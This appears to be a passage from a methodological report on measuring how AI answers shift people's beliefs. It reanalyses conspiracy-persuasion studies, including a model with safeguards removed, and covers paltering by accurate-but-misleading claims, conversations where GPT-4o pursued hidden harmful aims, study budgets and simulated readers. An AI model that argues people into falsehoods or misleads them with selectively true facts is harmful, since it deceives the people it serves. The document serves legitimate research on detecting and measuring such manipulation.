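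Restricting the claims to ones participants were unsure about probably affects the size of the result. Someone who rates their belief at 50 can move in either direction and has no firm opinion to defend, so a model would presumably shift beliefs less if people brought theories they had already rejected.

The claims also vary more than the word "conspiracy" suggests. The model that screened participants' descriptions had instructions to accept loosely related ideas, such as cryptid sightings, and to give people the benefit of the doubt about whether they were uncertain. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little credibility, though they acknowledge that some are true. But people who must name a theory they are unsure about may well pick one with some evidence behind it. In those cases, a rise in belief isn't necessarily a move towards a falsehood.

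Letting participants choose their own claims does not bias the comparison between the two groups. Judd and colleagues show that the difference between conditions remains unbiased even when participants aren't matched with items at random, as long as the researcher assigns participants to conditions at random. Both groups in Study 1 should therefore contain the same mixture of people and theories. Self-selection can still reduce precision, because the variance grows if people who are easy to persuade also pick theories that are easy to argue for. If we assume a reader spread and an item spread of 8 points each, together they contribute 128 to the variance when they are unrelated and 192 when their correlation is 0.5.

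Self-selection does prevent fair comparisons between theories. The next table gives results from Study 1 for four topics.

| Topic | Participants | Model argued for | Model argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination of John F. Kennedy | 178 | +13.8 | −14.3 |
| Covid-19 | 101 | +20.5 | −17.5 |
| Manipulation of US elections | 56 | +13.6 | −5.6 |
| 9/11 as an inside job | 43 | +19.2 | −26.0 |

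The model seems to have raised belief more for Covid theories than for Kennedy theories, by 6.7 points with a standard error of about 2.8. The difference could come from the theories or the people, because those who are unsure about Covid may differ in age, politics or trust from those who are unsure about Kennedy. Google DeepMind's study avoided this problem by assigning its policies at random. The smaller groups are too noisy to compare. For elections, for example, the interval around −5.6 runs from −18.5 to +7.3.

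### What a difference near zero can rule out

Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can talk people out of a conspiracy theory more easily than into one. In Study 1, after adjustment for starting beliefs, the rise in belief among people talked into a theory was 1.53 points larger than the fall among those talked out of one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.95 to 4.01. The difference is not statistically significant, and they conclude that the model was equally effective in both directions.

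A non-significant difference between two effects means that zero is compatible with the data, not that the effects are equal. The interval here also allows for the model having been up to 4 points better at promoting theories than at debunking them, or about 1 point worse. Relative to the 12.1-point fall, that is between a third better and 8 per cent worse. Study 1 therefore rules out a large advantage for truth, but not a fair-sized advantage for falsehood.

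To claim that two effects are equivalent, a researcher has to name a margin, or *equivalence bound*, below which a difference is too small to matter. The data support the claim if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The smallest margin a study can support is therefore the distance from zero to the farther end of its interval, which is 4.01 points for Study 1. The usual equivalence test is slightly more lenient because it uses a 90 per cent interval, and would allow a margin of 3.6 points.

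In Study 2, the difference was −0.97 points (interval −3.59 to 1.65). Averaging the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of 0.35 points (interval about −1.5 to 2.2). If removing the safeguards does not affect the comparison, the two studies together rule out a difference of more than about 2.2 points in either direction.

Ruling out a 1-point difference would take a far larger study. With about 6,700 people, the 95 per cent interval would extend 1 point to each side of the estimate, but it would fit inside the 1-point margin only if the estimate were exactly zero. The interval must be narrower than that because the estimate will vary by chance. The table shows how many participants a study needs for an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval falls inside the margin, assuming the same amount of noise as in Study 1.

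| Margin | Participants if the true difference is zero | Participants if the true difference is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,150 | 3,400 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 13,700 |
| 1 point | 18,400 | 54,900 |

Study 1 was therefore about the right size for a margin of 4 points. A margin of 1 point needs about 17 times as many people, and three times as many again if the true difference is half a point.

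Even 18,400 people would not settle the matter with this design, because both groups heard an argument and no group discussed something neutral. Suppose that thinking about a theory for 20 minutes makes it seem 0.8 points more plausible, whatever the model argues. This would add 0.8 to the rise and subtract 0.8 from the fall, so two equally persuasive models would appear to differ by 1.6 points, as much as Costello and colleagues found. A neutral group would measure this drift, but any error in that measurement would count twice in the comparison. If changes in that group had a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure), a three-group study would need about 40,000 people to rule out a 1-point difference.

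Two groups can also have the same average change in belief even if large changes are more common in one of them. In Study 1, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory, but rose that much for only 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale could explain part of the difference, because starting beliefs averaged about 55 in the group that heard the case against, and someone who starts at 55 can fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

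### Accurate claims that leave a false impression

The clearest advantage for truth appeared in Study 3, where the instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.8 points but left the fall at about 11. There were two reasons for the smaller rise. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often began by defending it and then turned against it as it set out the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 8 points, compared with 12 in Study 2. (Costello and colleagues call this a 67 per cent reduction, but their other figures imply that about 67 per cent of the effect remained.)

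Comparing only the conversations in which the model complied raises a sampling problem, because the theories it defended truthfully may be the ones with the most evidence. To address this, Costello and colleagues generated the opening reply the model would have given on the other side of each theory, then kept only the theories for which it would have argued both sides. On those, the rise was still 3.2 points smaller than the fall, but the interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1. The evidence that truthful arguments work better for debunking is therefore fairly weak when refusals are excluded.

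The remaining 8 points are a reason to be cautious about measuring deception by counting false statements. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 95,705 factual claims from the three studies, about 40 per conversation, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100.

| Average accuracy of the model's claims | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against |
|---|---|---|
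| Study 1 | 70 | 79 |
| Study 2 | 77 | 89 |
| Study 3 | 90 | 91 |

In Study 3, the two sides were almost equally accurate, yet one of them made people more confident in conspiracy theories. Misleading people with true statements is known as *paltering*. As a hypothetical example, a model could accurately report that a committee of Congress concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy had probably killed Kennedy, but leave out that a scientific panel later rejected the sound recording the committee had relied on. A fact-checker who rated each statement separately would find no errors.

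Costello and colleagues also found that belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations in Studies 1, 2 and 3. These results are weaker evidence of paltering than Study 3 as a whole, which changed the instructions for everyone. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and it varied by topic, so the most accurate conversations may have been about the theories closest to the truth. To measure paltering directly, researchers would need claims whose truth they have established in advance, which is hard when participants supply the claims.

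### Repeated topics, one prompt and one model

Participants described their theories in their own words, but many described the same theories. Software that groups texts by meaning sorted the most common theories into topics and left more unusual ones ungrouped. In Study 1, 16 per cent of the participants chose the Kennedy assassination and 9 per cent chose Covid.

This repetition is harmless if the conclusion covers only the theories that Americans currently name, because about 16 per cent of another sample of Americans would also choose Kennedy. But for a conclusion about conspiracy theories in general, including future ones, Kennedy counts as one topic however many people choose it. By the method used earlier for Jones and colleagues' puzzles, Study 1 then has the equivalent of at most 25 equally popular topics, even if everyone who chose a topic outside the four in the table above named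 a different theory.

Twenty-five topics are plenty for the main result but too few for fine comparisons. If the rise in belief varied between topics with a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval around 13.7 would run from about 10 to 17. If the difference between the two directions varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, its interval would widen to between −1.6 and 4.7. Adding participants would not help much, because most would choose the same popular topics and statistical power would again reach a ceiling. Ruling out a 1-point difference would be impossible if the standard deviation of the difference between topics were more than about 1.5 points. A researcher could avoid this ceiling by accepting at most 20 people per topic and asking anyone else who chose a full topic for another theory.

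The instructions to the model are a much smaller sample. Each study used one prompt for each direction, and those in Studies 1 and 2 were nearly identical, so their agreement is weak evidence about other prompts. Study 3 changed a few sentences, and the effect fell by more than half. That drop of about 7 points is as large as the gap between the Kennedy and Covid theories. Another way of asking for accuracy might have worked better or worse, and we can't tell which from having 818 different theories.

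The three studies provide only one model, or two if the version without safeguards counts separately. Testing several models would help, but the average effect could depend heavily on which ones the researcher included, because some might refuse to argue for conspiracy theories. Suppose three models each raised belief by 13 points and a fourth refused and left it unchanged. The average increase would be just under 10 points, with a standard error of 3.25, and a t test across the four models would fall just short of significance. For someone choosing a chatbot, though, the average matters less than the fact that one model refused and three did not.

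## What a study costs and whether model predictions can replace readers

Most of the money in an experiment on misleading answers pays for readers' time and for preparing items. A researcher can estimate both in advance and use the same calculation to work out how many items each reader should see. AI models can predict how readers will react for a fraction of a cent per answer, so a study would be almost free if those predictions were good enough to replace readers.

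### How many items each reader should see

Each reader spends a fixed c₀ minutes on consent, instructions and debriefing, plus c₁ minutes on each item, so a reader who sees m items takes c₀ + c₁m minutes. For illustration, we assume 8 fixed minutes and 2 minutes per item, which is enough for a first rating, a short answer and a second rating.

By the standard error formula given earlier, each reader contributes w² + 4s²/m to the variance, where w is the reader spread and s the residual. The number of readers needed is proportional to that contribution, so the total time is proportional to

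(w² + 4s²/m) × (c₀ + c₁m)

Multiplied out, this has two terms that don't depend on m, one that grows with m (w²c₁m) and one that shrinks (4s²c₀/m). The total is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which gives

m = √(4s²c₀ / (w²c₁))

With the earlier values of 8 points for w and 25 for s, this is √(2,500 × 8 / (64 × 2)) = 12.5, or in practice 12 items, six misleading and six honest. The table shows the cost of other choices in a study with 100 items and 80 per cent power to detect a 3-point shift.

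| Items per reader | Minutes per reader | Readers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2,590 | 520 |
| 6 | 20 | 950 | 315 |
| 12 | 32 | 540 | 290 |
| 20 | 48 | 375 | 300 |
| 40 | 88 | 250 | 365 |
| 100 | 208 | 175 | 610 |

Showing each reader anywhere from 8 to 20 items keeps the total within about 5 per cent of the minimum, so a researcher doesn't need precise values of w and s. The item spread doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how many items the study needs, but not how many each reader should see.

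The assumed times are probably too long for short answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people each rated 24 claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response, taking a median of 32 minutes. If instructions and similar tasks took 8 of those minutes, each item took one minute. At that speed, the best number of items is about 18, and the study needs about 175 hours instead of 290.

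Conversations take longer. At 10 minutes each (also an assumption), the formula gives five or six per reader, which would take about an hour. Few people would stay attentive for that long, but giving each reader two conversations instead of one would still cut the total time by at least a fifth.

Seeing many items could also change how readers respond. In the gambling task that Baker and colleagues analysed, people favoured the losing decks for about the first 20 choices and the winning decks over the last 40, so the overall average hid both preferences. Readers who catch the AI in one falsehood may trust it less afterwards, and the average over 12 items would then understate how far a single answer misleads. Showing the items in random order keeps this from affecting some questions more than others. Comparing each reader's responses to the first few items with their responses to the last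 few shows whether they changed.

### Budgets for a 3-point and a 1-point shift

When each reader sees 12 items, each contributes 64 + 2,500/12 = 272 to the variance. As before, a study of a 3-point shift with 100 items can allow readers to add 0.507 to the squared standard error. It therefore needs 272/0.507, or about 540 readers, whose work takes about 290 hours in total.

For a 1-point shift, the permitted total falls from 1.147 to 0.127. The minimum is then about 500 items, even with unlimited readers. If the researcher prepares 1,000 items, they account for 0.064 of that total, and the study needs about 4,300 readers and 2,300 hours, more than one person works in a year.

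Researchers usually recruit readers through an online platform and pay them by the hour. One such platform, Prolific, recommends at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. It adds a fee of 33.3 per cent for academics and non-profit organisations or about 43 per cent for companies. A reader who takes 32 minutes at $12 an hour earns $6.40 and costs a university $8.53. VAT, where it applies, is charged only on the fee, so a rate of 20 per cent adds about 5 per cent to a university's bill.

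Connect, a rival platform to Prolific, charges lower fees. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists them as 25 per cent for academics and non-profit organisations and 40 per cent for others. CloudResearch's *How many participants are you recruiting?* suggests paying $10 an hour to recruit quickly and more for demanding tasks. At $10 an hour, the 540 readers would cost a university $3,600 on Connect, compared with $4,600 on Prolific at $12 an hour.

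Somebody also has to write each item and check the facts. We assume this takes an hour per item, at $40 an hour. An hour is modest by the standards of published work. For example, Danry and colleagues had five people check the truth of each explanation. At 15 minutes per check, the two explanations for one headline would have taken two and a half hours of work, not counting the analysis of their logic.

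| | 3-point shift | 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 1,000 |
| Readers | 540 | 4,300 |
| Pay and academic fee on Prolific | $4,600 | $36,700 |
| Writing and checking items | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $8,600 | $76,700 |
| Total for four groups of readers, same items | $22,400 | $186,800 |
| Total for four models, new answers from each | $34,400 | $306,800 |

Detecting a shift one-third as large costs about nine times as much, because the numbers of readers and items needed both rise with the inverse square of the shift.

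The last two rows apply when a researcher wants an equally precise result for each of four age groups or each of four AI models. The age groups can all read the same answers, so only the cost of readers multiplies. Each new model produces its own answers, and somebody has to check them all, although some of the research behind each question will carry over.

Those rows don't cover tests of whether one model misleads people more than another. If different people read each model's answers, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 2,150 readers, four times as many as detecting a 3-point shift for one model. This assumes the difference varies between questions by 8 points. Detecting a 1.5-point difference takes about 8,600 readers and 400 questions, and costs about $105,000. Showing every reader both models' answers would reduce the number of readers needed by at most a quarter,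 because most of the noise comes from single responses.

### How many items to prepare

The cost of preparing items also determines how many the study should have. Let V be the largest acceptable squared standard error, t the item spread, and A the 272 that each reader contributes to the variance. If a reader costs C_r and an item C_i, the cheapest number of items is

q = (t² + t√(A × C_r / C_i)) / V

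The first part, t²/V, is the minimum number of items, and the rest is the number worth adding to save on readers. For the 3-point shift, with readers at $8.53 each:

| Cost per item | Cheapest number of items | Readers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 205 | 325 | $3,800 |
| $40 | 110 | 480 | $8,500 |
| $200 | 80 | 785 | $22,700 |

At $40 per item, the best number of items is about twice the minimum, so the 100 and 1,000 items assumed above are close to ideal. Even at $200 per item, the researcher should prepare well over the minimum of 56.

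### Showing each reader part of the item set

In both budgets, each reader sees only 12 of the 100 or 1,000 items. This is a *planned missingness* design, in which the researcher decides at random which responses not to collect. Because the choice is random, whether a response is missing doesn't depend on the reader or the item, and the collected responses fairly represent the missing ones.

A simple way to assign items is to shuffle the questions, give each reader the next 12, and reshuffle when too few remain. Six of the 12, chosen at random, appear with their misleading answer. Each question then gets about 65 readers in the study with 100 items and about 52 in the study with 1,000. Because readers' sets overlap in different ways, a mixed model can separate how gullible a reader is from how believable a misleading answer is.

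The line of R code given earlier works without changes because an item that a reader never saw has no row in the data file. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* used simulations to test restricted maximum likelihood, the default in lme4, and a Bayesian alternative. Both gave reliable estimates and adequate power even when a large share of the responses was missing.

If the study had 1,000 items and every reader judged all of them, each reader would need more than 33 hours. Some volunteers will do that, as the 60-hour rating task described earlier shows, but the study would still need about 1,050 readers and 35,000 hours in total, 15 times as many hours as with 12 items each.

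Prolific doesn't charge for readers who quit a study halfway, but they may not quit at random. If suspicious readers leave as soon as they notice a false answer, those who remain will be easier to mislead than the group the researcher recruited.

### How well models predict belief shifts

Readers account for about half the cost, so using a language model to predict their responses could save money. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *The Hidden Puppet Master* against the reactions of 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each person asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and exchanged five to ten messages with it. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. People rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

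The researchers then gave four models the statement, the person's first rating and the whole conversation, and asked each model to predict the second rating.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error, in points | Average error, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.27 (−2.48 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.80 (+1.47 to +4.13) |
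| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.14 (+0.85 to +3.43) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.13 (−1.43 to +1.17) |

The correlations show that the models could partly predict people's changes. Programs designed to detect manipulation did much worse, and their highest correlation was 0.14. But predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of people's actual changes. GPT-4o's error was about a tenth smaller than that, and Llama's was hardly smaller at all.

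The average errors are small on a scale of 100 but large compared with the effects that researchers want to measure. The published figures imply that beliefs moved by an average of about 3.3 points, and Llama's average prediction was nearly twice that. DeepSeek's average was accurate, but its interval includes an error of 1 point, which is as large as the whole effect assumed in the larger of the two budgets. When the researchers added each person's demographic details and personality scores, DeepSeek's average error grew to −1.21.

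A constant error would cancel in a comparison between misleading and honest answers. Llama's error wasn't constant, because it overestimated belief change more when the hidden aim was harmful. For the other three models, Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between conditions, but they compared only the size of the errors, not their direction. If a model's predictions were 3 points too high for misleading conversations and 3 points too low for honest ones, its accuracy would be the same in both conditions, but it would overstate the difference in belief change between them by 6 points.

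The models also had each person's messages to work from, and a reply such as "good point, I hadn't thought of that" reveals a lot about that person's reaction. In a study without readers, a model would have to predict reactions to a fixed answer without these clues.

All four models are now old, and current ones may well do better. A researcher can test this cheaply by asking current models to predict the results of an unpublished experiment, so that the results aren't in their training data.

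### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

Inaccurate predictions can still be useful if a researcher measures how wrong they are. *Prediction-powered inference* combines predictions for every case with human results for a random subset. The estimate is the average prediction over all cases, plus the average of the human result minus the prediction in the subset.

Suppose a model predicts the belief shift for each of 1,000 questions, and its predictions average 5.0 points. The researcher tests a random 100 of these questions on real readers. For those 100, the model's predictions averaged 5.2 points, but the readers' average shift was 3.1. The predictions were 2.1 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 questions is 5.0 − 2.1 = 2.9 points. This estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased, because the random subset measures the model's bias.

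The benefit is extra precision, and it depends on how well the predictions track the human results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective sample size as

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of cases with human results, N is the total number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between predictions and human results. The table shows how much larger the human sample effectively becomes.

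| Squared correlation ρ² | Ten cases predicted for each one tested on people | Unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (DeepSeek V3.1 in Shen and colleagues' study) | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.21 (GPT-4o in the same study) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |

In Arawjo's simulations, adding predictions that had a squared correlation of 0.4 with human results was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human results, and Arawjo recommends aiming for that level. Below 0.2, the gain can shrink to almost nothing and the predictions aren't worth using. All four models in *The Hidden Puppet Master* were below 0.2 or barely above it. The last column shows that generating more predictions soon stops helping, since even an infinite number at 0.4 is equivalent to only 1.7 times as many human results.

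Arawjo developed this advice for models that grade text and warns against using them in place of human participants, but the same arithmetic applies here. The researcher must choose the human-tested cases at random and must not use them to improve the model's instructions, because that would make the model look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human results per condition and sets 15 as the minimum.

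Arawjo found that skipping the correction is often most dangerous when a model agrees closely with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, tests on uncorrected model scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent model's scores contain less noise than an erratic model's, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

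One of Arawjo's examples uses synthetic data to compare two styles of written feedback, scored by a model that gives higher scores to long texts. The model's scores showed no difference between the styles (−0.08 points out of 25). After correction with 15 human scores per style, the plainer style scored 1.43 points higher (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Misleading and honest answers often differ in length too, so scores from such a model could easily show a belief shift that didn't happen or miss one that did.

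### Simulated readers and statistical power

Some researchers want to replace the readers with models. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues that this can raise statistical power at almost no cost. In Yang's example, the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and replacing 100 people with 1,000 simulated answers raises the power from 52 per cent to above 99.9 per cent.

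The calculation is correct if simulated answers have the same average as human ones. If they don't, the expected squared error of the estimate is

b² + σ²/N

where b is the bias, σ the standard deviation of the answers and N their number. More answers shrink only the second term. The situation is the same as recruiting thousands of readers for six questions, except that here the remaining error comes from the model and not from the choice of questions.

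Suppose misleading answers have no effect on people, but the simulation is biased by 0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the bias is 2.5 points, which is between the average errors of Gemini and Llama in Shen and colleagues' study.

| Simulated answers | Power in Yang's example, with no bias | False positives with a bias of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 17% |
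| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Yang acknowledges this problem in the paper's theorems, where the error cannot fall below the squared bias. The method requires at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers to measure the bias. If the estimated bias is as large as the effect of interest, the researcher has to abandon the simulation. Yang also excludes safety-critical applications and situations unlike anything in the model's training data, which may rule out many studies of new AI systems.

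These safeguards have two weaknesses. The rule for giving up uses the average bias across conditions, but an experiment measures the difference between conditions. If a simulation is 3 points too high for misleading answers and 3 points too low for honest ones, its average bias is zero, so it passes even though it overstates the shift by 6 points. Yang does advise plotting the bias for each condition, which might reveal the problem. The rule for choosing the number of simulated answers accounts for bias that makes a real effect harder to detect, but ignores that bias can also create a false one.

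The savings are doubtful too. In Yang's main cost example, a survey with 1,000 people in each of two conditions costs $16,000. The alternative uses 500 people and 3,246 simulated answers and costs $4,006, including $6.49 for the simulated answers. The example assumes that the 500 people's answers reveal a bias of 0.004 in the simulated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the effect of interest is 0.05. But if the original survey was just large enough to detect that effect with 80 per cent power, 500 people can measure a difference between conditions only to within about 0.07 either way. Unless the simulated answers closely track individual people's answers, the researcher couldn't distinguish a bias of 0.004 from one as large as the effect.

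Yang's final safeguard is an equivalence test, which checks that the simulated and human effects differ by less than a chosen margin. The test also needs a large human sample. One of the paper's worked examples, with 100 people per condition and a margin of 0.02, reports a p value below 0.01, but with the stated variances it couldn't be lower than about 0.3 even if the two effects matched exactly. A human sample large enough for the test would usually be large enough to answer the original question.

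Past experiments also suggest that simulated readers show too many effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people, so a significant simulated result is weak evidence that people would show the same effect. The paper concludes that agreement with people in past studies can't rule out bias in a new one, so simulations alone suit exploration and pilot work, while confirming a hypothesis requires human data.

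*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents reproduce 12 human experiments, uses as many simulated participants as each original study had people. This keeps the simulated results from looking more certain than the original results, but it doesn't remove the simulation's bias.

### Using predictions to cover more items

Models may be better at predicting an answer's average effect than one person's reaction, because individual reactions are mostly noise and averages over many people are much less noisy. If changes in belief have an item spread and a reader spread of 8 points each and a residual of 25, a model that predicted every item's true effect exactly would still explain only 64/753, or about 8 per cent, of the variation in single responses. No model could then reach a squared correlation of 0.4 by predicting single responses. *This human study did not involve human subjects*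 cites two large collections of experiments in which predicted and actual effects correlated at roughly 0.85 and 0.5 (0.72 and 0.25 when squared), although the models overestimated the effects. Experiments differ from each other more than questions within one experiment do, so predictions for single questions may be less accurate.

Predictions therefore seem most promising as a way to cover more questions. Suppose a researcher can show readers only 50 questions. As calculated earlier, that is too few to detect a 3-point shift with 80 per cent power, however many readers take part. Now suppose a model also predicts the shifts for another 450 questions from the same population, and its predictions have a squared correlation of 0.4 with the true shifts. About 830 readers would then be enough, because the predictions reduce the uncertainty from testing only 50 questions.

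But planned missingness usually does this better. Somebody has to write and check answers to the other 450 questions before the study can include them. The researcher can then spread readers over all 500 questions at no extra cost per reader, and about 270 readers are enough without any predictions.

That leaves cases in which readers can't see most of the items, such as a study where an ethics board might allow them to see only a few false answers about medicine. Even then, the correction works only if the items shown to readers are a random sample of the full set, and a board would more likely pick the harmless ones.

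A better use for predictions is to search for the most misleading answers. Suppose a model writes 5,000 misleading answers with an average shift of 3 points and an item spread of 8, and another model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true shifts. The 50 answers with the highest predictions would have a true average of about 14 points. At the $0.002 per response that Yang assumes, this search would cost $10, and the researcher would have to fact-check only those 50 answers before testing them on people. Bias in the predictions could make the search less effective without distorting the shift measured in new readers.
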